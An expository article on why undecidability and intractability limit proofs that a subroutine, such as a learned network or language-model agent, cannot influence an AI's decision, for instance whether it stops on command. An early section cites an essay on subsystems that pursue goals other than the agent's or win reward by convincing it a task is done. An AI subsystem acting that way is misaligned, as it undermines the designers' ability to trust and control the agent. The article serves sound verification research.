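# Intractability and undecidability as limits on proving that a bounded computation cannot influence a decision

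## What would it mean to prove that a subroutine cannot influence a decision?

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove, rather than test, that a program behaves as its designers intend. Undecidability and intractability limit what it can prove. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however much time and memory it uses. Others are intractable, meaning that an algorithm exists, but every known one needs time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the question. Even a question about a fairly small program can therefore take a computer longer to answer than anyone can wait.

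Both limits affect the design of artificial agents. An AI that chooses actions is rarely a single piece of code. The decision program is the AI's own procedure for choosing an action, and a subroutine is any program that it calls in the process. A subroutine might be a learned network that classifies images, a route planner with a time limit, or a module from an outside vendor. The designers did not write all of these, and nobody can learn much from reading some of them. For some decisions, such as whether to stop on command, the designers may want a whitelist of subroutines that the decision program may run because someone has proved that they cannot change the outcome.

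*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives three reasons why part of an agent might work against the whole. First, an agent that builds houses may delegate the stairs to a subsystem that cares only about stairs. Second, it is hard to ask a subsystem to do a task without rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the agent that it has done the task. Third, machine learning searches a very large space of programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may be optimizing for something other than the score. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design from start to finish. They doubt that anyone can design every subsystem that way, and a learned network is the obvious exception.

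### Influence and non-influence

Let x be an input to the decision program, say a camera image together with a user's instruction, and let X be the set of admissible inputs, the ones that the designers want the guarantee to cover. Write S(x) for the answer that the subroutine S returns when the decision program runs on x. Write D(x, a) for the action that the decision program chooses on x when it receives the answer a. Finally, fix a default answer d, a value that the designers could have typed into the code in place of the call to S. Then:

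- S **influences** D if D(x, S(x)) ≠ D(x, d) for at least one x in X.
- S has **non-influence** on D if D(x, S(x)) = D(x, d) for every x in X.

Non-influence is what a designer must prove before putting S on the whitelist.

A subroutine that influenced nothing would serve no purpose, so the definition is useful only relative to a particular decision. For example, a translation network should change the text that an assistant sends, but its designers may want proof that it cannot change whether the assistant shuts down when a user presses the button.

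Whether a subroutine has influence also depends on the choice of default, d. A subroutine that always returns the same answer carries no information, yet it has influence if that answer differs from d and the difference changes the action. This seems right for a designer who worries about being steered, since a module that vetoes every action has a large effect on what the agent does.

The definition covers only the answer that S returns. A subroutine could also affect the decision program in other ways, for instance by taking a long time or overwriting shared memory, and a proof of non-influence assumes that something else prevents these other effects.

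### Noninterference in computer security

Computer security has studied a close relative of this property for decades. Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, presented a formalism called strong dependency for tracking how information passes through a system, and used it to show that constraints on the initial state can eliminate unwanted paths. (Shrinking the set X does something similar here: a subroutine may influence a decision on some inputs and lose that influence when the designers rule those inputs out.)

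Five years later, *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the definition that became standard. It models a computer as a state machine with sets of users, states, and commands, a function that updates the state when a user issues a command, and a function that determines what each user sees in each state. An input is a sequence w of pairs, each made up of a user and a command. Given two groups of users, G and G′, p(w) is what remains of w after deleting every pair whose user belongs to G. The group G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′, u sees the same thing after w as after p(w).

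Goguen and Meseguer's own example applies the same idea to a set of commands instead of a group of users. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with user u, then nobody can use them to change what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that it does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, uses nearly the same vocabulary as this section when it says that one domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other later sees.

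Non-influence applies the same idea to a program and its subroutine. The subroutine stands in for the group G, the decision stands in for what u sees, and substituting the default answer corresponds to deleting the commands. Both definitions compare two runs, one with the suspect part active and one without it. A log of a single run therefore cannot establish influence by itself, because it does not record what would have happened otherwise. Goguen and Meseguer also drew a boundary much like the one drawn above around the returned answer. They assumed that the output function captures everything the system gives its users, and left aside whatever users might learn by other means.

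Similar definitions in the literature have different requirements. In *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, Volpano and Smith define noninterference for programs whose inputs and outputs carry security levels: changing only inputs at higher levels can never change an output at a lower level. They were concerned with secrets, but one can replace "secret" with "untrusted" and treat the subroutine's answer as the untrusted input. The decision must then stay the same for every answer S could conceivably give. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a closely related idea in causal models of decision-making, where a policy responds to a variable if some intervention that sets the variable to a chosen value would change the decision in some circumstances.

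Both of these range over all possible values of the answer, whereas influence concerns only the answers that S actually gives. Suppose a decision program would behave differently if S returned 1, but S always returns the default, 0. The program responds to S in the sense of *Agent Incentives*, because setting the answer to 1 would change the decision, yet S has no influence. The stronger requirement depends only on the decision program, so one can check it without examining S. The weaker one is difficult to check because it also depends on what S does.

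### A running example

Consider the simplest decision program for which the question is not trivial. It acts unless S returns 1, and the default answer is 0. One can think of S as a veto. If S returns 0, or anything else apart from 1, the program does what it would have done with the default. So S has influence exactly when it returns 1 on some admissible input. The comparison between two runs has collapsed into a question about S by itself: does this program ever return 1? For now, let the admissible inputs be all the natural numbers, with no upper limit on their size, and let S be any program whatsoever. (A later section replaces S with a circuit, a finite network of logic gates.)

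Running S on a great many inputs and checking the outputs would not prove that it cannot influence the decision. The essay from MIRI explains why, using a toy problem that is almost the mirror image of the example, in which a program must only ever output 1 and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(L), a version of the Busy Beaver function, be the longest finite wait for a 0 among them. An observer who cannot understand the code and wants complete certainty has to watch for that long, and BB(L) grows faster than any computable function.

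Averaging over programs does not help much. Even if all but one of the programs of length L were easy cases, the average wait would be BB(L) divided by an exponential function of L, which still outgrows every computable function. Favoring programs that finish quickly does not help either, because the first 0 can come far later in a slightly longer program.

If we could examine the code ourselves, the problem would be easy for a short, plain program. The essay's remark that it would be easy does not hold in general, for reasons that go back to the 1930s.

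### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program ever stops when started on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no decider exists for it, where a decider is an algorithm that always halts with a correct yes or no. If a decider H existed, a programmer could use it to write a program K that takes the text of any program p and runs H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. K loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When K is started on its own text, it therefore halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

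This also applies to the running example. For any machine M with its input built in, we can write a subroutine that ignores its own input, simulates M step by step, and returns 1 if M halts. The subroutine returns 1, and so influences the decision, exactly when M halts. A decider for influence could therefore determine whether M halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no decider for influence can exist.

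One could reasonably object to this version of the proof that if M runs forever, so does the subroutine, and a decision program that waits for its answer never finishes, which is itself a change in behavior. The objection no longer applies if the subroutine, on input n, simulates M for only n steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This subroutine always finishes, and it returns 1 on some input if and only if M halts. The question is therefore undecidable even for subroutines that always return an answer, as long as there is no bound on the inputs.

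### Rice's theorem

This argument depends little on vetoes or on the number 1. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A semantic property of a program depends only on the function the program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, and not on how the code is written. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program has it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

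The proof follows the pattern above. Suppose an algorithm P decides some non-trivial semantic property, and that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program b has it. Given any machine M, we can write a program T that first simulates M and then, if the simulation halts, runs b on T's input and returns the result.

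- If M halts, T computes the same function as b, so T has the property.
- If M does not halt, T never returns anything, so T lacks the property.

We could determine whether M halts by applying P to the text of T. P only has to read T, not run it, and writing T is a mechanical process that always finishes. A working P would therefore solve the halting problem.

"Returns 1 on some input" is a semantic property, and it is non-trivial because a program that always returns 1 has it and one that always returns 0 does not. The theorem therefore covers the running example. It also covers most other decision programs, because once D and the default are fixed, whether S has influence depends only on the answers S gives. The exceptions are decision programs for which either every S has influence or none does, such as a program that ignores S's answer.

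The theorem applies only to semantic properties. We can check whether a program's text contains a certain instruction by reading it, and whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Halting within five steps is not a semantic property because it depends on how the program works, and two programs that compute the same function can take different amounts of time.

### One method for all programs, or one proof for one program

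Rice's theorem implies that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Every proposed decider gives a wrong answer or no answer on some program, but that program can differ from one decider to the next. The theorem does not imply that some program makes every decider fail, or that nobody can ever know what a program will do. For any single subroutine, the correct answer is either yes or no, so either the trivial algorithm that always prints yes or the one that always prints no gets it right.

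Many individual programs are easy to prove harmless. If S can only return a constant 0 written in its last line, reading the code is enough. If S returns the remainder when n(n + 1) is divided by 2, the remainder is always 0 because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Other programs are harder for reasons unrelated to deciders. Suppose S returns 1 when n is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. Proving this S harmless is equivalent to proving Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which implies that no such n exists.

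If S can influence the decision, a search can confirm it. The search runs S on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on. If S returns 1 on any input, the search eventually finds it. No procedure does the same for non-influence, which is the verdict a whitelist needs. If one did, running it alongside the search would always produce an answer, but the question is undecidable.

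Searching for proofs does not get around this limit. A computer can list all the proofs in a formal system one after another. If a single sound system could prove every harmless subroutine harmless, searching its list of proofs would be the procedure that cannot exist. So every sound system leaves some harmless subroutines that it cannot prove harmless, although a stronger system may well prove one that a weaker system cannot.

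A whitelist does not strictly need a decider, though. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a weaker test for a different problem, that an AI might run computations that amount to conscious beings. The test returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for very many computations that are not people, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for one that is. A test for non-influence could work the same way, with "proved harmless" and "don't know" as its verdicts, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

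The theorem implies that any test that never wrongly clears a program must return "don't know" for infinitely many harmless ones. If it missed only a finite number, a programmer could add those to it as a list, and the resulting test would decide every case, which the theorem rules out. These omissions may be tolerable if the test can clear the subroutines that the designers want to use, but a test that returns "don't know" for everything is useless, even though it never wrongly clears a program.

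### Measuring difficulty when a decider exists

The proofs above need unlimited inputs or unlimited running time. Where a decider does exist, complexity theory classifies the yes-or-no problem by how long the decider takes. It measures that time against n, the number of bits needed to write the question down.

**P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n³. Computer scientists use it as a rough stand-in for what is feasible.

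**NP** contains the problems in which every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of data that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. A certificate may be far harder to find than to check. One problem in NP is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and the certificate is such an assignment.

**coNP** is the counterpart in which every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula is true under all assignments is in coNP, because a single failing assignment refutes it. If the inputs are short and S is fast, deciding whether S returns 1 on some input (influence) is in NP, and deciding whether it never does (non-influence) is in coNP.

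**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. **EXPTIME** contains those that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of n.

A problem is hard for one of these classes if a fast procedure can translate every problem in the class into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for the whole class. It is complete for the class if it is both hard for the class and in it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP and may be much harder.

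P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so no EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Nearly everyone in the field believes the same is true of problems complete for NP, coNP or PSPACE, but no one has proved it.

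## Which limits on a computation make its influence decidable?

Influence becomes decidable once the designers fix both the number of input bits and the number of steps. Suppose that every admissible input fits in n bits and that the decision program waits at most t steps for S to answer. If S takes longer, the decision program stops it and uses the default, d. A brute-force decider then works as follows:

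1. Go through the 2ⁿ possible inputs one at a time, skipping any that are not admissible.
2. Run S on the current input x for at most t steps. Let a be its answer, or d if it has not answered by then.
3. Run the decision program on x with the answer a, and again with d.
4. If the two actions differ, stop and report influence. If no input produces a difference, report non-influence.

The decision program also needs a step limit, or step 3 might never finish. If that limit is also about t, the whole search takes roughly 2ⁿ × t steps. For 20 input bits, that is about a million runs of S, but for 100 input bits, a computer completing a billion runs per second would need about 40 trillion years.

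Rice's theorem does not rule out this decider, because the cutoff makes the question depend on more than the function that S computes. In the running example, a subroutine that takes t + 1 steps to return 1 does not influence the decision, but a faster subroutine that computes the same function does.

Limiting the inputs does not by itself make a computation's influence decidable. Without a step limit, the halting-problem proof applies even if there is only one admissible input, because the subroutine in that proof ignores its input.

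### Limited memory

A memory limit can replace the step limit. A program's configuration is its complete state at one moment, including the values of its variables and its position in the code. In a deterministic program, each configuration determines the next, so a program that returns to an earlier configuration will loop forever. A program with s bits of state has at most 2ˢ configurations. If it is still running after 2ˢ steps, it must have repeated one and will never stop. The brute-force decider can therefore use 2ˢ as its step limit.

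The s bits must cover everything that can change while the program runs. A program that reads a clock or receives messages could reach the same configuration twice and behave differently each time. For the argument to hold, designers would have to count the clock readings and messages as part of the input.

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) describes a test that applies this idea to arbitrary programs. The test simulates a program for up to 99ⁿ steps, where n is the combined size of the program and its input. It returns "yes" if the program stops, "no" if a configuration repeats, and "I don't know" otherwise. It cannot classify programs that keep reaching new configurations, for example by counting upward forever. A program with limited memory eventually runs out of new configurations.

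Every physical computer has finite memory, so undecidability never applies to a real machine. This doesn't help much, because even one kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ configurations, too many to check one by one. And if the designers want a proof that still holds when someone adds more memory, it must cover a program without a fixed memory limit, so undecidability can apply again.

### Fast programs with unlimited inputs

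A time limit does not make influence decidable if the limit grows with the length of the input. The halting-problem proof still works if S simulates the machine M for only as many steps as its input has symbols, which takes little longer than reading the input. Each input is easy to check, but nobody can say in advance how long an input we would have to try. (Logic has a similar result in Trakhtenbrot's theorem, under which no decider can determine whether a statement holds in every finite structure.)

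*Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) examines a closely related question, whether a given Turing machine always stops within T(n) steps on inputs of length n. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on one or more unlimited tapes. For machines with several tapes, Gajser found that the question is undecidable exactly when T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n.

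If T(n) is smaller than n + 1 for some length n, a machine that stays within the limit at that length never reads past the first n symbols of any input. It runs the same way on all longer inputs that begin with the same n symbols, so only finitely many cases need checking. Once the limit lets the machine read its whole input and detect the end, it can use the input as a timer while it simulates another machine on a different tape.

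By the same reasoning, a fixed cutoff makes influence decidable even when there is no limit on input length. Suppose S reads its input from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and the decision program stops it after t steps, where t is the same for every input. S then sees at most the first t symbols, so in the running example we can find out whether it ever returns 1 by trying all inputs of up to t symbols.

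The designers have to enforce the cutoff. Gajser also proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. So no general method can confirm a vendor's claim that a module is fast, but the decision program can always stop a module that takes too long.

Influence is also decidable for inputs of any length if the program's memory is fixed. A program that reads its input once from start to end and has s bits of state is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. If an automaton with q states accepts an input of q or more symbols, it must visit some state twice while reading it. We can remove the symbols between the two visits without changing the outcome. Repeating this produces an accepted input with fewer than q symbols, so we can decide whether the automaton accepts any input by testing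 only those shorter than q symbols.

This produces an exception for single-tape Turing machines, which must work on the same tape that holds the input. If such a machine runs within Cn + D steps for known constants C and D, Gajser's algorithm converts it into an equivalent finite automaton. Its influence is then decidable, even though it has as much time, up to a constant factor, as S above, whose influence is undecidable. S needs somewhere to run its simulation while it counts the symbols of its input.

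Memory that grows in proportion to the input makes the question undecidable again. S could treat its input as a supposed record of M's run, from the first step until M halts, and return 1 if every step follows correctly from the one before. S needs little memory beyond the input to check this. A correct record exists exactly when M halts.

### Networks with real-valued inputs

Influence is decidable for many neural networks, even though the decider cannot try every input. Mathematically, a network usually takes real numbers as inputs, and even one input between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible values.

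A common type of network alternates weighted sums with the function ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for all others. Suppose S runs such a network and returns 1 if the network's output reaches a threshold. Deciding whether S has influence is then a reachability problem, which means determining whether some allowed input produces an output in a specified set.

Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. Once we choose one of these two cases for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and the choices themselves become linear inequalities. Standard algorithms can determine whether any input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ combinations of cases, so a decider can check each one. (The problem is NP-complete.)

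Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1), or the closely related tanh. These functions are curved, so we cannot split them into a finite number of linear cases. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects verifying such networks to an open problem in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a decider exists for statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparison. It has been an open question since the 1950s whether one still exists when the statements can also use the exponential function.

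A toy network from Isac and colleagues helps to show where the difficulty lies. It takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

The value of y can never reach 3, because the expression inside the sigmoid would have to be at least ln 3, which is about 1.099, and its largest possible value is 1. A few digits of ln 3 are enough to show this. In a deeper network, both sides of the comparison can contain nested exponentials. If the two sides are exactly equal, calculating more digits never settles the comparison, and nobody has proved a general rule for when to stop.

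Isac and colleagues proved the connection in both directions. Replacing each y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ turns a question about a network into one of Tarski's statements, so a decider for Tarski's problem would also decide questions about sigmoid and tanh networks.

The other direction uses networks that contain a further function called NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

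ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

The right-hand side uses only NLReLU and the inverses of sigmoid and tanh, so questions about these networks can express logarithms. Logarithms can express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. Isac and colleagues used this to show that a decider for these networks would solve Tarski's problem.

They acknowledge that NLReLU is less widely used than the other functions. Without NLReLU, only the first direction holds, so ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks might have a decider even if Tarski's problem does not. There is also some reason to expect that Tarski's problem has a decider, because Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a widely believed but unproved statement in number theory, is true.

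Designers can avoid the difficulty by accepting a small margin of error and asking whether the output can come within some small distance ε of the threshold, instead of whether it can reach it. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this version is decidable. The error is safe for a whitelist because the decider never clears a subroutine that reaches the threshold, though it may reject a harmless one that comes close. Isac and colleagues also report that exact questions are decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

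A deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so a network with a fixed number of inputs has only finitely many possible inputs. Its influence is therefore decidable whatever smooth function it uses. Tarski's problem concerns the idealized network with exact real numbers. Rounding can make the two networks' outputs differ, so a proof about the idealized network does not automatically cover the deployed one.

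### Language models

Current language models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. A transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. With a fixed window and fixed numerical precision, one pass through the network is a finite computation. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. The brute-force decider therefore applies in principle, even if the model generates a limited number of tokens before it answers.

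Without a limit on input length, influence can be undecidable even for a computation that makes a single pass. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence and return one value. They asked whether any input makes a given encoder output 1, the same question as in the running example.

Sälzer and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle has a finite set of tiles, rules for which tiles may be neighbors, and a required first and last tile. The goal is to fill a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The staircase may have any number of rows. No decider can determine which of these puzzles have a solution. For each puzzle, they constructed a four-layer encoder that reads a list of tiles and outputs 1 exactly when the list is a correct solution. As with the record of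 M's run, the encoder only has to check the list it is given, and the undecidability comes from asking whether a correct list of any length exists.

The result holds even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But it depends on hard attention, a simplified mechanism that uses only the positions with the highest scores. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to softmax attention.

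They also proved that the question becomes decidable when the encoder uses a fixed number of bits for each number. Much as in the argument for finite automata, an encoder with fixed precision can make only a limited number of distinctions, so any sufficiently long input that makes it output 1 contains a stretch that we can remove without changing the output. A decider therefore only needs to check inputs up to a certain length, which can be exponential in the size of the encoder.

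### What the proofs of Turing-completeness assume

Many papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every computable function, some transformer computes it. Rice's theorem would apply to deployed models if this were true of them, but each proof lets some resource grow without limit.

The original proof, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), uses hard attention and exact fractions, which can require any number of digits. *Big Bird* (2020) calls the assumption of unlimited precision unrealistic but necessary, because a transformer with limited precision is a finite-state machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces hard attention with softmax, but its proof also needs precision that grows with the length of the computation.

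Other proofs depend on a growing context window. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that a single transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. It acknowledges that the construction uses an unbounded window, while practical models have a bounded one. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed and shows how computing power depends on the window size. For any s(n) that is at least n, transformers with a window proportional to s(n) solve the same problems as Turing machines with memory proportional to s(n), so matching a machine with unlimited memory requires an unlimited window.

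In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct transformers with softmax attention and rounding much like those of deployed models. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, each transformer handles only computations within a time or memory limit chosen in advance, and a higher limit requires a deeper and wider network.

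*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares fourteen papers that claim transformers are Turing-complete or use one to simulate a Turing machine. All fourteen assume a context window that grows, and only two keep the precision constant. The paper argues that these results describe a family of ever-larger models and do not establish that any fixed, deployed model is Turing-complete.

What a fixed model can compute on longer texts depends on the software around it, which chooses the tokens that go into the window at each step. Cui and colleagues analyzed several designs:

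- **Summarizing.** The software replaces older text with a short summary whenever the window fills up. The whole system then needs only a constant amount of memory, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, and its influence is decidable even for unlimited inputs.
- **Appending.** The software adds each new token to the end of the text and moves the window forward by one token. Such systems have the same power as Turing machines whose memory is proportional to the input, even with a window of only two tokens. Their influence is therefore undecidable if the inputs are unlimited.
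- **External memory.** The model can read from and write to storage that never runs out. Such systems are Turing-complete.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. But an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine.

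When a decision program calls such an agent as a subroutine, the agent's influence on the decision is therefore undecidable if nothing limits the agent's running time or memory. If the input length and the number of steps have fixed limits, the brute-force decider works again, provided it can also simulate the agent's tools.

The table gives the verdict for each case in the running example, where S has influence if it returns 1 on some admissible input.

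| Subroutine | Admissible inputs | Is influence decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program, no time or memory limit | Even a single one | No | S can simulate M and return 1 if M halts |
| Program with at most t steps | n bits | Yes | Brute force takes about 2ⁿ × t steps |
| Program with s bits of state | n bits | Yes | After 2ˢ steps, it has stopped or is in a loop |
| Program with at most t steps | Any length | Yes | It reads at most t symbols |
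| Finite automaton | Any length | Yes | If it accepts any input, it accepts a short one |
| Program with time or memory proportional to input length | Any length | No (single-tape machines with a known linear time limit are an exception) | S can simulate M for longer on longer inputs, or check a record of M's run |
| ReLU network | Real numbers in a fixed range | Yes | It splits into finitely many linear cases |
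| Sigmoid or tanh network, exact question | Real numbers in a fixed range | Unknown in general | A decider for Tarski's problem would settle it |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, with a margin of error | Real numbers in a fixed range | Yes | Exact ties no longer matter |
| Transformer with fixed precision, one pass | Bounded length | Yes | There are finitely many inputs |
| Transformer encoder with hard attention and growing precision | Any length | No | It can check solutions to tiling puzzles |
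| Transformer encoder with fixed precision | Any length | Yes | If any input makes it output 1, one of limited length does |
| Language model that summarizes older text | Any length | Yes | It is equivalent to a finite automaton |
| Language model that appends to its text | Any length | No | Its memory grows with the input |
| Language-model agent with unlimited time and external memory | Even a single one | No | It can simulate any Turing machine |

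## How hard is the question once it is decidable?

The brute-force decider is too slow for all but short inputs. Whether a much faster decider could exist depends on which limits the designers impose and exactly what they want to know.

### The running example as a circuit

A circuit has a fixed number of input bits and no loops, so a computer can find its output by evaluating each logic gate once. Circuits are the standard model of a bounded computation because a compiler can convert any program that runs for at most t steps on inputs of a fixed length into a circuit whose size is polynomial in t and the length of the program. Roughly, the circuit has one layer of gates per step, and each layer computes the program's next configuration from its current one.

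Let S be a circuit with n input bits and one output bit. As before, the decision program acts unless S returns 1, and the default answer is 0. S then has influence exactly when some combination of input bits makes it output 1. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the circuit satisfiability problem.

For example, suppose S reads three bits, a, b and c, and returns 1 when all of these conditions hold:

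- At least one of a and b is 1.
- If a is 1, then c is 1.
- If b is 1, then c is 1.
- a and c are not both 1.

If a were 1, c would also have to be 1, but a and c cannot both be 1. So a is 0, which means b must be 1, and therefore c must be 1. The input a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 meets every condition, so S has influence. The other seven inputs each fail at least one condition.

If we also require that b and c are not both 1, no values of a, b and c satisfy all the conditions. At least one of a and b must be 1, and either one forces c to be 1, but c cannot be 1 when a or b is 1. The new S therefore always returns 0 and has non-influence.

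Running the original S once on the right input is enough to confirm that it influences the decision. Confirming that the new S has no influence requires trying all eight inputs or following an argument that covers them all. With 64 input bits, one run can still confirm influence, but ruling it out by trial means checking 2⁶⁴ inputs, and nobody knows whether a short argument always exists.

Influence is in NP because an input that makes S return 1 is a certificate. It is also NP-hard. Every problem in NP has a fast program that checks its certificates, and for any instance we can quickly convert that program into a circuit whose input bits encode a possible certificate. The circuit outputs 1 on some input exactly when the answer is yes, so a fast decider for influence would give a fast decider for every problem in NP. Influence is therefore NP-complete, and non-influence is coNP-complete.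 Influence stays in NP for more complicated decision programs if they run in polynomial time and a computer can quickly check whether an input is admissible. The certificate is then an admissible input on which the decision program's two actions differ.

This is evidence that the problem is difficult, but not proof. Influence and non-influence can each be decided in polynomial time if and only if P equals NP. Even if P differs from NP, the best method might take far fewer than 2ⁿ steps while still being slower than any polynomial. To rule that out, researchers usually assume the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture under which no method for satisfiability takes substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps in the worst case.

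### One known input

The problem is much easier if the designers care about only one input. They can run the program on that input and stop it after t steps. For circuits, Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, contrast satisfiability with evaluation, which means finding a circuit's output on a given input and takes polynomial time. They note that satisfiability takes about 2ⁿ runs with only black-box access.

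Could someone read the code and predict the result in far fewer than t steps? *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, a 2016 essay by the software developer Ron Pressler, explains why no method can do this for every program. The problem is called bounded halting: does a given program halt on a given input within t steps? Pressler's argument is a version of Turing's proof with a clock:

1. Suppose H always answers this question correctly in at most t − 2 steps.
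2. Write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts within t steps when given its own text.
3. If H returns no, G stops immediately. If H returns yes, G loops for another t steps.
4. Run G on its own text. If H returns no, G halts within t steps. If H returns yes, G runs for longer than t steps. H is wrong either way.

Pressler acknowledges that this sketch ignores the extra time one machine needs to simulate another. The rigorous version is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Its modern form for Turing machines with several tapes states that, for any reasonable time limit f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that these machines can solve in time proportional to f(n) × log f(n) but not in time that grows more slowly than f(n). The proof does not depend on whether P differs from NP.

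Pressler's summary is that you can't find out what a program will do faster than by running it. This is true of general methods, but the behavior of many individual programs can be predicted faster. A program that counts to a trillion and then returns 0 takes a trillion steps to run, but a reader can tell immediately that it will return 0.

The theorem also does little to stop designers from vetting S on one known input. If the decision program can wait t steps for S during normal use, they can wait that long during a test.

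Pressler also argues that no general method can handle K inputs in less than K times the time it needs for one. Even if that is right for some lists of inputs, it can't explain why non-influence is hard. A proof that every method needs about 2ⁿ × t steps to cover all n-bit inputs would also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

### Large time limits

A time limit of 10¹⁸ steps takes only 60 bits to write in binary, so a decider that simulates S up to the limit takes time exponential in the length of the question.

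When the step limit is written in binary, deciding whether S returns 1 is EXPTIME-complete, even on a single known input. Hardness follows almost directly from the definition. Any problem in EXPTIME has a program that solves it within some exponential time limit, so we can write down that program, its input and the limit, and ask whether the program returns 1 in time. Pressler uses the same kind of translation to argue that verification is "the hardest problem in computer science", because any problem with a known time limit becomes a question about what some program returns.

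The time hierarchy theorem separates P from EXPTIME, so this result rules out a polynomial-time decider even if P equals NP. But the difficulty comes entirely from letting S run for an enormous number of steps. If we measure running time against t itself, the problem for one known input is again in P, and influence over all n-bit inputs is again in NP. NP-completeness is therefore more relevant to designers who choose a limit their decision program can wait for, although it is the mathematically weaker result.

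### Limited memory

Suppose S has s bits of memory and no step limit. Testing even one input may then take up to 2ˢ steps, but the decider needs little memory, because it can test inputs one at a time, reusing the same memory and adding only a step counter. Influence is therefore in PSPACE, and it is also PSPACE-complete.

Pressler gives an example of how a short program can be this hard to analyze. It has seven one-line functions and six true-or-false variables, with no loops and no recursion (functions that call themselves). Each of the first six functions calls the next one twice, once with a new variable set to true and once with it set to false, and combines the results. Together they compute whether this statement is true:

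For every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d such that for every e there is an f that makes ((a and b) or c) and (not d) and (e or f) true.

This statement is easy to settle by hand. If a and c are both false, "(a and b) or c" is false whatever b is, so the whole statement is false. In general, deciding such statements is PSPACE-complete. Each extra variable adds one line to the program and doubles the number of combinations of values. The program has no inputs, so the difficulty does not come from having many inputs to check.

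A polynomial-time decider remains conceivable here, although it would imply that P equals NP.

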